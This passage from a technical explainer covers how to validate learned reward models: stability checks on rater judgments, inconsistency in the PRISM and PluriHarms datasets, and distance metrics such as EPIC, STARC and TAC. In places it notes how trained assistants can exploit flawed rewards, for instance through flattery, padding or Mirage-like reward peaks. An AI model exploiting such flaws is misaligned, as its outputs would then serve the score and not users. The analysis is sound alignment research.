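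Suppose the woman does invest in the restaurant. Perhaps she wants financial security and underestimates the risk, or perhaps she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at each moment. She might want nothing and act from habit, or she might want the opposite of everything she does and always choose the worst action for getting it. Each explanation can fit every action she will ever take, so we can't tell which is right by watching her in more situations.

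When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. They find that preferring short programs favours the wrong explanations, because the absurd ones are among the shortest. A sensible explanation is also about as long as its opposite, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. A realistic account of human error has to be long, since it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

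The argument is open to doubt because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the step that makes realistic explanations long is a conjecture with qualitative support. The mirror image is still a problem on its own, since an objective with the wrong sign is the worst possible result. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about one another's wants and errors, and infer that people must already share such assumptions. An assumption can be as simple as "nobody who asks about a headache wants to be poisoned". Choice data cannot supply these assumptions, so the company has to state its own and defend them with reasons.

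### If there is no fact to recover

Armstrong goes further in *Learning values, or defining them?*, which compares two questions. The first is whether a teapot is orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody has looked, but there is surely an answer. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. Everyone already knows the relevant facts, and the answer depends on whether "won" refers to the official result or to a result within the rules.

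Armstrong thinks that value-learning procedures in practice define a person's reward, although papers often present them as estimates of a true reward. Engineers who believe in a hidden true reward will respond to a bad result by trying to make the procedure converge better. Armstrong wants them to ask whether the procedure defines the reward well.

On this view, validating a reward model is like reviewing a voting system. The company could check whether trivial changes in wording alter the result, whether anyone can manipulate the system, and whether the people it affects accept it once they understand how it works. These tests are demanding, and a reward model could fail all of them.

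Several proposals show how a procedure might reach decisions without relying on one fixed set of values. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider people who must weigh one person's gain against another's with no common scale. Each estimates how much is at stake for both, and they adjust their estimates until they agree. The outcome is a convention that could have been different. A validator could check whether real people reach such agreements and keep to them, and whether the result depends on who gives way first. Agreement would not be enough, since two people can agree on a plan that harms a third.

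Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* deals with one person whose values change. It combines the beliefs and values of past, present and future selves, with weights that depend on how closely the selves are connected. Suppose the woman's present self gives the restaurant 9 points and keeping her savings 4, while her future self would give them 3 and 8. With equal weights, both options average 6, so any shift in the weights would favor one of them. Validation could test the forecast of her future values and measure how much the advice depends on the weights, but it could not find the correct weights.

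In Abram Demski's proposal, people first specify several groups of question-answering AI systems that they consider safe. Systems from one group then rank the members of another, the best-ranked members form a new group, and the process repeats until further rounds change nothing. Every standard remains open to revision. The systems could settle on a shared error, so a validator would have to examine the starting groups and the changes in each round as well as the final agreement.

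### The reply that values are facts

De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts with a structure that makes them predictable. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things that almost everyone wants. Many wants depend on other wants in this way. A woman who values a flu vaccine only as protection against flu should value it according to how much she thinks it reduces her risk. If avoiding flu is worth 100 points to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccine is worth 6 points to her, or nothing if she learns that she is already immune.

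A validator can test this, because a learned objective that has captured why she wants the vaccine should predict her change of mind, while one that has merely attached a reward to vaccination will not. Repeated success at such predictions, across new situations and new beliefs, would be hard to explain if there were no facts about what people want. Yet the smoker example shows that these facts don't decide which wants an assistant should serve, a question de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Armstrong similarly answers believers in a true reward that nobody has yet defined it satisfactorily, so we should focus on the procedure.

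For a validator, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Even in the disputed match, whether the ball touched Maradona's hand was a matter of fact. So is whether a user would choose the same answer next week, or change her mind after learning the risks. Someone has to decide which facts about the user should define help, and the written claim should label that choice as a decision.

### The claim for the advice assistant

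With invented details, the company's claim might read as follows.

> When an adult asks for advice about money, work, health or family, the reward model should give the higher score to whichever of two answers the user would judge more helpful after hearing the main risks and alternatives and thinking for a week. An answer that would seriously harm someone else does not count as helpful. The company will use the scores to train the assistant, not to compare topics.

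The claim makes considered judgment the target and lets harm to others override it. These two decisions have to be justified by argument rather than data. The rest of the claim can be tested, and the company sets its thresholds before it sees any results.

| Step | What the company assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Raters try to choose the more helpful answer and can recognise plain mistakes | Raters choose an answer with an obvious, dangerous error in more than 5% of test pairs |
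| Generalisation | The same choices would come from other raters, or from the same raters later | Raters reverse more than a quarter of their own choices after two weeks |
| Extrapolation | Scores follow users' considered judgments, and help is what raises them | Informed users prefer the lower-scoring answer in 40% of pairs or more, or padding raises a score as much as a missing warning does |
| Implications | Training on the score makes the assistant more helpful | Scores rise after training, but informed users do not prefer the new answers to the old ones |

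A failed test may undermine only part of the claim. If informed users disagree with the scores only on health questions, the company can exclude health from the claim and stop training on the health scores. If they disagree on every topic, the company can still say that the reward model predicts raters' choices, but it must stop saying that the scores measure help.

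## Checking that the human judgments are stable

The advice company's claim assumes that its raters would make the same choices again. If they wouldn't, their choices are partly random, both those used to train the reward model and any later ones used to test it. The company can check this by asking the raters to choose again before it tests the reward model.

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality, although the facts are the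 same. A rater may have no view on which of two greetings is better, and may form a view about the restaurant plan only when asked.

### Four ways of asking again

| Check | What the company does | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Shows the same pair of answers later and hides the first choice | Raters answer without a settled opinion |
| Reword | Changes the wording but not the request | Raters respond to phrasing |
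| Swap | Reverses the order of the two answers | Raters favour a position on the screen |
| Ask around | Asks several questions about the same value | Raters have no general view behind their single answers |

Repeating a comparison and swapping the order of its answers need separate tests. A rater who always picks the answer on the left agrees with herself every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed annotators pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings were very stable, which is evidence against both inconsistency over time and bias toward one position. If the ratings had been unstable, however, this combined test could not have shown which of the two was responsible.

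The timing of repeated questions also matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied choices about who should receive a kidney transplant. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions, their answers are noisy, but if they do so mainly between sessions, they may have changed their minds.

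A reworded question must keep the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair, but reject a pair in which one version asks whether a response is accurate and the other asks whether it is accurate and complete. Asking several questions about one value is the least conclusive check, because a person may have good reasons to treat two cases differently.

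For routine work, they suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who is guessing between two answers, since a guesser would match 15 or more earlier choices only about 2% of the time. But 20 repeats are too few to rank careful raters, because someone who repeats 75% of her choices in the long run could easily match anywhere from 11 to 19.

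### Consistent misreading

Suppose a rater thinks "help" means encouragement. She prefers the answer that praises the restaurant plan whether she is asked today or next week, whichever answer comes first, and however the question is worded. She also prefers encouraging answers about jobs and diets, so she passes all four checks. Her preferences are real and stable, but they aren't about what the company wants to measure.

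An annotator can make consistent judgments that other annotators would not share. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study of grammar in medieval Latin texts, reports that its sole annotator, the author, repeated over 99% of earlier decisions on phrases that recurred weeks or months later. It notes that a second annotator might still have decided differently, and that consistency is easiest on recurring phrases.

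Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criterion. They also suggest differential item functioning, a statistical method that looks for questions that groups answer differently even though they are otherwise alike on what the test measures. If older and younger annotators agree about money but split on questions about grief, the company should ask both groups what they took "help" to mean. Comparing groups won't reveal a misreading that everyone shares, though an interview might. Rewriting the instructions can correct a misreading, but a real difference in values would remain.

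### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and scored the answers on a slider. The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

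The researchers looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with related content close together. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), compared with 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

They then examined 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same message. They sorted these cases into four types.

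| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as a misunderstood task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

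PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers checked stability with seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical terms.

Finally, they divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. As mentioned earlier, filtering out the less consistent half flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

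### Problems with the counts

Several of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two answers were not identical, so a person might reasonably have scored one higher. An appendix also gives a very different total for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%). The appendix includes 26,582 pairs with a similarity of exactly 1, but participants rarely sent the same message twice, since the dataset's codebook lists 26,673 different messages among 27,172. Most of the pairs in this larger count must therefore be different answers to a single message, which people were supposed to tell apart.

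Even the exact repeats may partly reflect the interface. After the first message of a conversation, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model together. If the two were identical, a participant might have scored one and ignored the other. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at 50, where the slider stays if nobody moves it, and four of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50.

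PluriHarms used embeddings to match prompts by subject, not by how harmful they were. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers expected annotators to score the two prompts differently. In one of these pairs, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second asks for a much more graphic one. By the appendix's definitions, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are cases in which an annotator scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. After accounting for the expected direction, the researchers found 78 strongly inconsistent observations out of 673, or 11.6%. One researcher set the expected directions, and another reader might disagree about some of them.

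The four types also depend on interpretation. The researchers treated a case as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about its content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk unsurprisingly fell into that type. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes do not show how common non-attitudes are.

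The 18.6% figure has the most serious problems. PluriHarms divided annotators by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. This isn't a repeat test, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of every severity. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 95 looks inconsistent, even though the scores reflect a real difference between the questions.

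The researchers then simulated majority votes by groups of five annotators. Drawing the groups only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the reported figure, so the effect of filtering is closer to 11%. Some of those verdicts would have changed even if the researchers had removed half of the annotators at random, because about 64% of the prompts came from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where votes are close.

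The study still shows that some people score equivalent requests very differently, but it does not establish how often this happens in preference data generally.

### Noise and inattention

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that better statistical models can account for the inconsistency. The Bradley-Terry model can include a separate sensitivity for each annotator, like the number k in the previous section. Someone who answers at random then gets a sensitivity near zero and hardly affects the rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four types need different treatment and that the inconsistency leans towards lenient judgments of harm. Their evidence for the lean is weak because it comes from the doubtful division of annotators, but they are right that the types need different treatment. If a phrase such as "as a professional" makes most raters prefer an answer, a noise model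 will include the phrase's effect in the reward, and only a rewording check would reveal this.

Inattention may explain some of the inconsistent judgments, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and depend on the content and wording of the prompts. Still, inattention fits several of their examples. A person who gives 91 to a reply that only repeats the question has probably not read it. An annotator can also pass an attention check early and tire later, so repeats should be spread over the whole task.

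### The best accuracy a model could reach

Instability limits how well any model can predict people's choices. Suppose that a rater has a stable preference about every pair of answers, but that each choice she makes matches it with probability 0.8, independently of her other choices. The formula used earlier for agreement between two raters also gives the probability that she repeats an answer:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

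A model that captured all her stable preferences would correctly predict 80% of her single choices, and no model could do better. Her repeat rate is lower, at 68%, because noise in both of her choices affects it, while noise in only one choice affects the accuracy of a prediction.

The ceiling changes how to interpret a reward model's accuracy. If the company's raters behaved like this, a model with 74% accuracy would identify the stable preference in 90% of pairs, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. But 80% is the highest ceiling consistent with a repeat rate of 68%. As with two raters, the ceiling would be only 68% if the rater were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest.

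*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a user, happened to find the same repeat rate. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better.

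With 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which would put the most optimistic ceiling between 69% and 88%. The formula is also only approximate here, because participants could call a pair about the same. Because consistency was low, the researchers tested their model only on strong preferences, where it was 72.8% accurate. A repeat rate of 73.9% implies a ceiling of at most about 85%, so the model was perhaps 12 points short of the best possible result. In a sample this small, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Accuracy on strong preferences also doesn't show how well the model does when users barely care.

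*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) tested consistency in another way, by bringing back 530 PRISM participants after two years. People both rated and ranked four models after each set of conversations, and the two methods agreed on the best model 68.8% of the time. The researchers used this figure as a ceiling for language models that imitated the participants, although a perfect predictor could exceed it for the reason given above. The best imitation picked the right favourite only 40.1% of the time, so the exact ceiling made little difference. People's general statements seemed much steadier, with 92.0% agreeing that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But they were shown their old statements, and it is easier to agree with a statement than to produce it again.

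### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Noise also makes two measures look less closely related than the qualities they measure. Suppose the company scores 500 answers in two ways, once from raters' comparisons and once from users' reports a week later, and the scores have a correlation of 0.56. The reliability of the first measure is 0.64, which means that 64% of the variation in its scores is stable and the rest is noise. The reliability of the second is 0.81. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

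0.56 / √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.56 / 0.72 ≈ 0.78.

Even if both measures captured exactly the same quality, noise would limit their observed correlation to about 0.72. The corrected figure of 0.78 estimates the correlation without noise. It suggests that the measures have a lot in common but are not interchangeable.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If raters and users both overvalue long answers, that shared error is stable, so it counts as signal and raises the corrected correlation. A correlation of 0.78 could therefore come partly from a shared bias toward long answers.

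The reliabilities must also be of the right kind and come from comparable sets of answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a language model mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. A common reliability coefficient, based on agreement among the checklist items, was 0.52 both for the model's marks and for marks with no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. If the company took its first reliability from a set of answers that were very alike and got 0.36 instead of 0.64, the corrected correlation would be 1.04, which is impossible.

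### Dropping, down-weighting or asking again

When the checks find unstable judgments, the company can drop them, give them less weight or ask again. Dropping makes sense for a rater who matches her own earlier choices only half the time, or for a question on which nobody has a view. It is riskier for raters who are only somewhat inconsistent, because it changes whose judgments count. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half of the raters would have made the standard of harm stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company cannot avoid the problem by recruiting differently. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

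Down-weighting keeps everyone's judgments but multiplies each person's share of the training penalty by a measure of reliability. Using the rate at which raters repeat their choices as that measure gives too much influence to raters who are close to guessing. A rater whose choices match her stable preference 80% of the time repeats 68% of them, while one who matches 55% of the time repeats about 50%, so the second rater would get about three-quarters as much influence as the first. If both vote on the same pair and their errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). That is 1.39 for the first rater and 0.20 for the second, a ratio of about seven to one.

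Asking again costs more but adds information. If each answer matches a stable preference with probability 0.8, the majority of three independent answers matches it about 90% of the time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored the subjectivity of 250 texts. Their first scores hardly correlated with each other, but their second scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Chance may explain some of this improvement, because the annotators had initially disagreed widely on many of the texts, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt. Second answers may also be more thoughtful, which would suit the advice company because its claim is about what users would judge helpful after a week's thought.

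The company had decided in advance that its claim would be in doubt if raters reversed more than a quarter of their choices after two weeks. In the memory study, participants failed to repeat 32% of their choices after three days. The company could test its own raters by asking them to judge 200 randomly chosen pairs again, half shown in the original order and half in the opposite order. With 200 pairs, it could be reasonably sure that the true reversal rate is below a quarter only if raters reversed about 19% of their choices or fewer.

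## Comparing objectives learned in different ways

Raters can answer consistently and still share a mistake, and asking them again will not reveal it. The company can look for such mistakes by learning the objective again with a different method and measuring how well the two results agree. Agreement between different methods is evidence of convergent validity.

### Learning the objective again

| What the company changes | Example | What a disagreement might reveal |
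|---|---|---|
| The people | Ask the users who wrote the questions, not paid raters | A misreading peculiar to the first group |
| The kind of feedback | Ask for marks from 1 to 10 on single answers, not a choice between two | An error caused by the format, such as a liking for whichever answer looks longer beside the other |
| The base model | Start from another developer's language model | A leaning the reward model had before it saw any ratings |

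Changing one thing at a time shows which change matters, but the two reward models still share everything else, so their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability. Agreement is stronger evidence when the company changes all three at once.

Switching from one inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to another can be a smaller change than it looks. Skalse notes that most of these algorithms assume people behave optimally apart from some noise. Two algorithms that share this assumption can therefore misread the same habitual mistake as the same preference.

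### EPIC

Raw scores are a poor basis for comparing reward functions because they include differences that cannot change the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that ignores these differences. It converts each reward function to a standard form (*canonicalisation*) and then correlates the results.

For a move from situation s to situation s′ by action a, the standard form is

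C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[β · r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − β · r(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and E[ ] averages over them. The formula adds the average reward for moves out of the new situation, then subtracts both the average for moves out of the old one and an overall average.

In the old town example, the learned reward added ten points for entering and took ten back for leaving. Suppose that a quarter of the randomly drawn places lie in the old town, and ignore discounting (β = 1). For a move into the old town, the extra points come to:

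- 10 for the move itself;
- −7.5 on average for moves out of the new place, since three-quarters of them leave the old town;
- 2.5 on average for moves out of the starting place, which the formula subtracts;
- 0 on average for all moves, since entries and exits cancel.

The total is 10 − 7.5 − 2.5 − 0 = 0, so the bonus disappears. The same cancellation works for any credit attached to a situation.

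EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

A correlation of 0.82 gives a distance of √0.09 = 0.30. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones 1. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

For an assistant that gives single answers, canonicalisation amounts to subtracting each question's average score from the scores of its answers. Skipping this step can hide a complete disagreement, as in this invented example with three answers to each of two questions.

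| | Mortgage answers | Knee answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 5, 4, 3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Reward model B | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 |

The raw scores correlate at 0.71 because both models score mortgage answers higher. After subtracting each question's average score, the correlation is −1. The models rank each question's answers in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on *regret*, the reward lost under one objective by following the best policy for another. The regret is at most

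16 · K · ‖r‖ · distance / (1 − β),

where ‖r‖ is the typical size of the rewards, and K is at least 1 and grows when the sampled moves poorly cover what the policies do. The limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2 / (1 − β), so the formula is informative only for distances below 1/8, or correlations above about 0.97.

EPIC also depends on which moves are sampled. A test reward called Mirage matched the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random moves and nearly 0 on an expert's moves, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which reached the remote spot more often. Policies trained on Mirage failed badly. The advice company should therefore compare its reward models on answers from trained assistants as well as ordinary ones, since training may lead to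 answers that raters never saw.

### What DARD and STARC repair

EPIC draws situations independently, so it also scores moves that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, so a learned reward's scores for such moves are likely to be arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw next situations that could plausibly occur. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. However, it is less robust than EPIC to changes in how the environment works.

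*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies two further problems with EPIC. EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically. It also measures regret against the size of the rewards, when it should use the gap between the best and worst totals a policy could achieve. If every policy earns between 99 and 100 points, losing one point looks small next to the total but is the largest loss possible.

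STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. It removes credits attached to situations and also averages each reward over what may happen next, so rewards with the same average count as equivalent as long as the probabilities of what happens next stay the same. It then rescales the two rewards and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

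In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, the distances' correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

Distances estimated from samples can be far from their theoretical values. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and an equivalent version of it was about 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate for an exactly opposite reward was 1.71, so the ranking was still right, but 0.90 alone would have been misleading. A validator can guard against this by also estimating the distance between one of the rewards and an equivalent version of it, which shows what the estimate gives when there is no real difference.

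### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function with a person's preferences directly. A person looks at pairs of *trajectories*, recorded courses of behaviour such as drives or conversations, and says which is better. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the reward function's totals reproduce those verdicts:

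(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of concordant pairs, which the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they order oppositely. X counts pairs tied only in the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's judgment. With 70 concordant pairs, 20 discordant pairs and 10 tied only in the reward, the coefficient is

(70 − 20) / √(100 × 90) = 50 / 94.9 ≈ 0.53.

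The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 80% agreement gives 0.6. The same formula can compare two learned rewards by using one reward's rankings in place of the person's.

Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps engineers. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. They chose one that produced a good policy 41% more often when they saw the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time for the six who saw the coefficient and 20% of the time for the five who did not. Those who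 saw it also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

These results show that the coefficient helps engineers match someone's preferences, but not that those preferences are right. In the landing study, the "domain expert" was one of the researchers. The 2026 study also turns the coefficient into a training objective called Soft-TAC. Testing a reward model trained this way requires new judgments, because the model has already been fitted to the old ones.

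### A metric for cases with no known reward

A few easy comparisons may not distinguish a good reward from a mediocre one. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues generate a longer ranking from the same kind of data. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) needs pairs of trajectories with one in each pair marked as preferred, but no known reward.

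The method first trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. It uses the preferred ones to estimate how valuable each action is to an expert. It then shifts the imitating policy towards the more valuable actions in small steps, saving several versions. If the estimates are right, each version is better than the one before.

The candidate reward scores sample runs from every version. PPAC is the rank correlation between those scores and the order in which the method produced the versions, averaged over starting situations. A reward that orders five versions correctly except for swapping the last two would get 0.9.

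In a simulated running task, PPAC was 0.99 for the true reward, 0.75 for a reward with a small bonus for an irrelevant goal, and 0.52 for a reward with a large bonus. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was 1 for all three, but its comparisons were easy because each was between a fully trained policy and a half-trained one.

PPAC assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one expert who behaves optimally under the unknown true reward. The assumption was reasonable in these tests because the researchers had trained that expert on the true reward. It is doubtful for advice, where the preferred answer may just be the less bad one. If raters favour flattery, each new version will flatter more, and a reward model with the same bias will score close to 1. Wang and colleagues also warn that a high score applies only to situations like those in the recorded trajectories.

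### Are larger clusters more likely to be right?

Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers without a ground truth could cluster reward models by the distances between them. They write that "larger clusters are more likely to be correct" because several methods reached a similar result.

Their own maze experiment supports the idea. They learned the reward in four ways: from numerical labels, from comparisons, and from demonstrations with two versions of one algorithm. On the mixed sample, the distances from the true reward were 0.026, 0.057, 0.404 and 0.894, in that order. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the first two rewards are at most 0.083 apart, while the two learned from demonstrations are at least 0.490 apart. Someone who did not know the true reward would have found one close pair, and both rewards in that pair were close to the true one.

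But the experiment generated all its data from the true reward, so there was no common human error for the methods to learn. The correct reward was the only thing likely to make them agree. Methods trained on human data can also agree because they have learned the same human error.

Reward models can also agree because they share a base model, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* For each model size, they trained five base models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on data like their training data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of many answers and scored its choice with the others. Reward models from the same base gave the chosen answers higher scores than those from other bases did, which suggests that they shared the first model's errors.

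Combining reward models built on different base models helped, but the reward models still shared some errors. For example, assistants trained on the combined score overused formulaic answer formats. The overlap is unsurprising, since the base models had the same design and were trained on the same text, and the reward models learned from the same human preferences.

Recent studies of language models used as judges found similar problems across developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, since accurate judges would all appear to fail on the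 mislabeled items. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason four models all failed the same 6 of 46 difficult questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using judges from different developers did not restore independence when the judges shared a prompt.

Researchers still use the cluster argument. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) measures quality by averaging the scores of two reward models, which correlate at 0.925, and cites agreement among reward models and judges from five families as support. The study repeats a main analysis with each of the two reward models separately and finds results in the same direction. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one model's quirks, but all five families could still share a preference for, say, polished prose.

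The size of a cluster of reward models is a poor guide to whether the cluster is right, because a company can make it as large as it likes by retraining on the same comparisons. The company should first group reward models that share data, annotators or a base model, and then check whether the groups agree.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show how much the base model can affect what a reward model favours. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama more strongly favoured words about *agency*, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma more strongly favoured words about *communion*,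 or relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the base models, before any reward training.

In related work from 2025, the base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how reward models ranked words. Two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences, had different top answers. These were variations of "Love" for the model built on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama.

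Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings to see whether more human data removes the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 or more. A third family, built on Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. These training runs used small models, and most of the tests used one-word answers, so we can't tell how much the leanings would change a page of advice.

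The Qwen reward models leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma ones. If the advice company trained one reward model on each of the three base models, the Gemma and Qwen reward models might agree with each other but not with the Llama one. This majority would result from the company's choice of base models and would not be evidence of what its users want.

### What low agreement can mean

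Some disagreement comes from chance in training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14, depending on the answer. Part of this variance may be harmless, because comparing answers to a question doesn't determine their average score. The company should retrain its original reward model with a new random seed and use the agreement between the two models as a baseline. It should also correct for noise in the human judgments, using the correction for unreliability described earlier.

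Any remaining disagreement may mean that one method is bad or that the construct is vague. These causes are easy to confuse. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two language models scored how well responses matched what a user wanted to hear, a criterion their instructions described in one sentence. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.438. On a more concrete criterion, the correlation between two models was 0.745. The study attributes the lower figure to the vague description. But the first comparison paired Claude with a small Llama model, and the second paired Claude with GPT-4.1 mini, so the weaker Llama model could also be the reason.

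A better test keeps the methods the same and changes only the question. Suppose the advice company compares new reward models with its original one and gets these hypothetical results.

| Change from the original | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed only | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Different base model | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Marks on single answers | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Users in place of raters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
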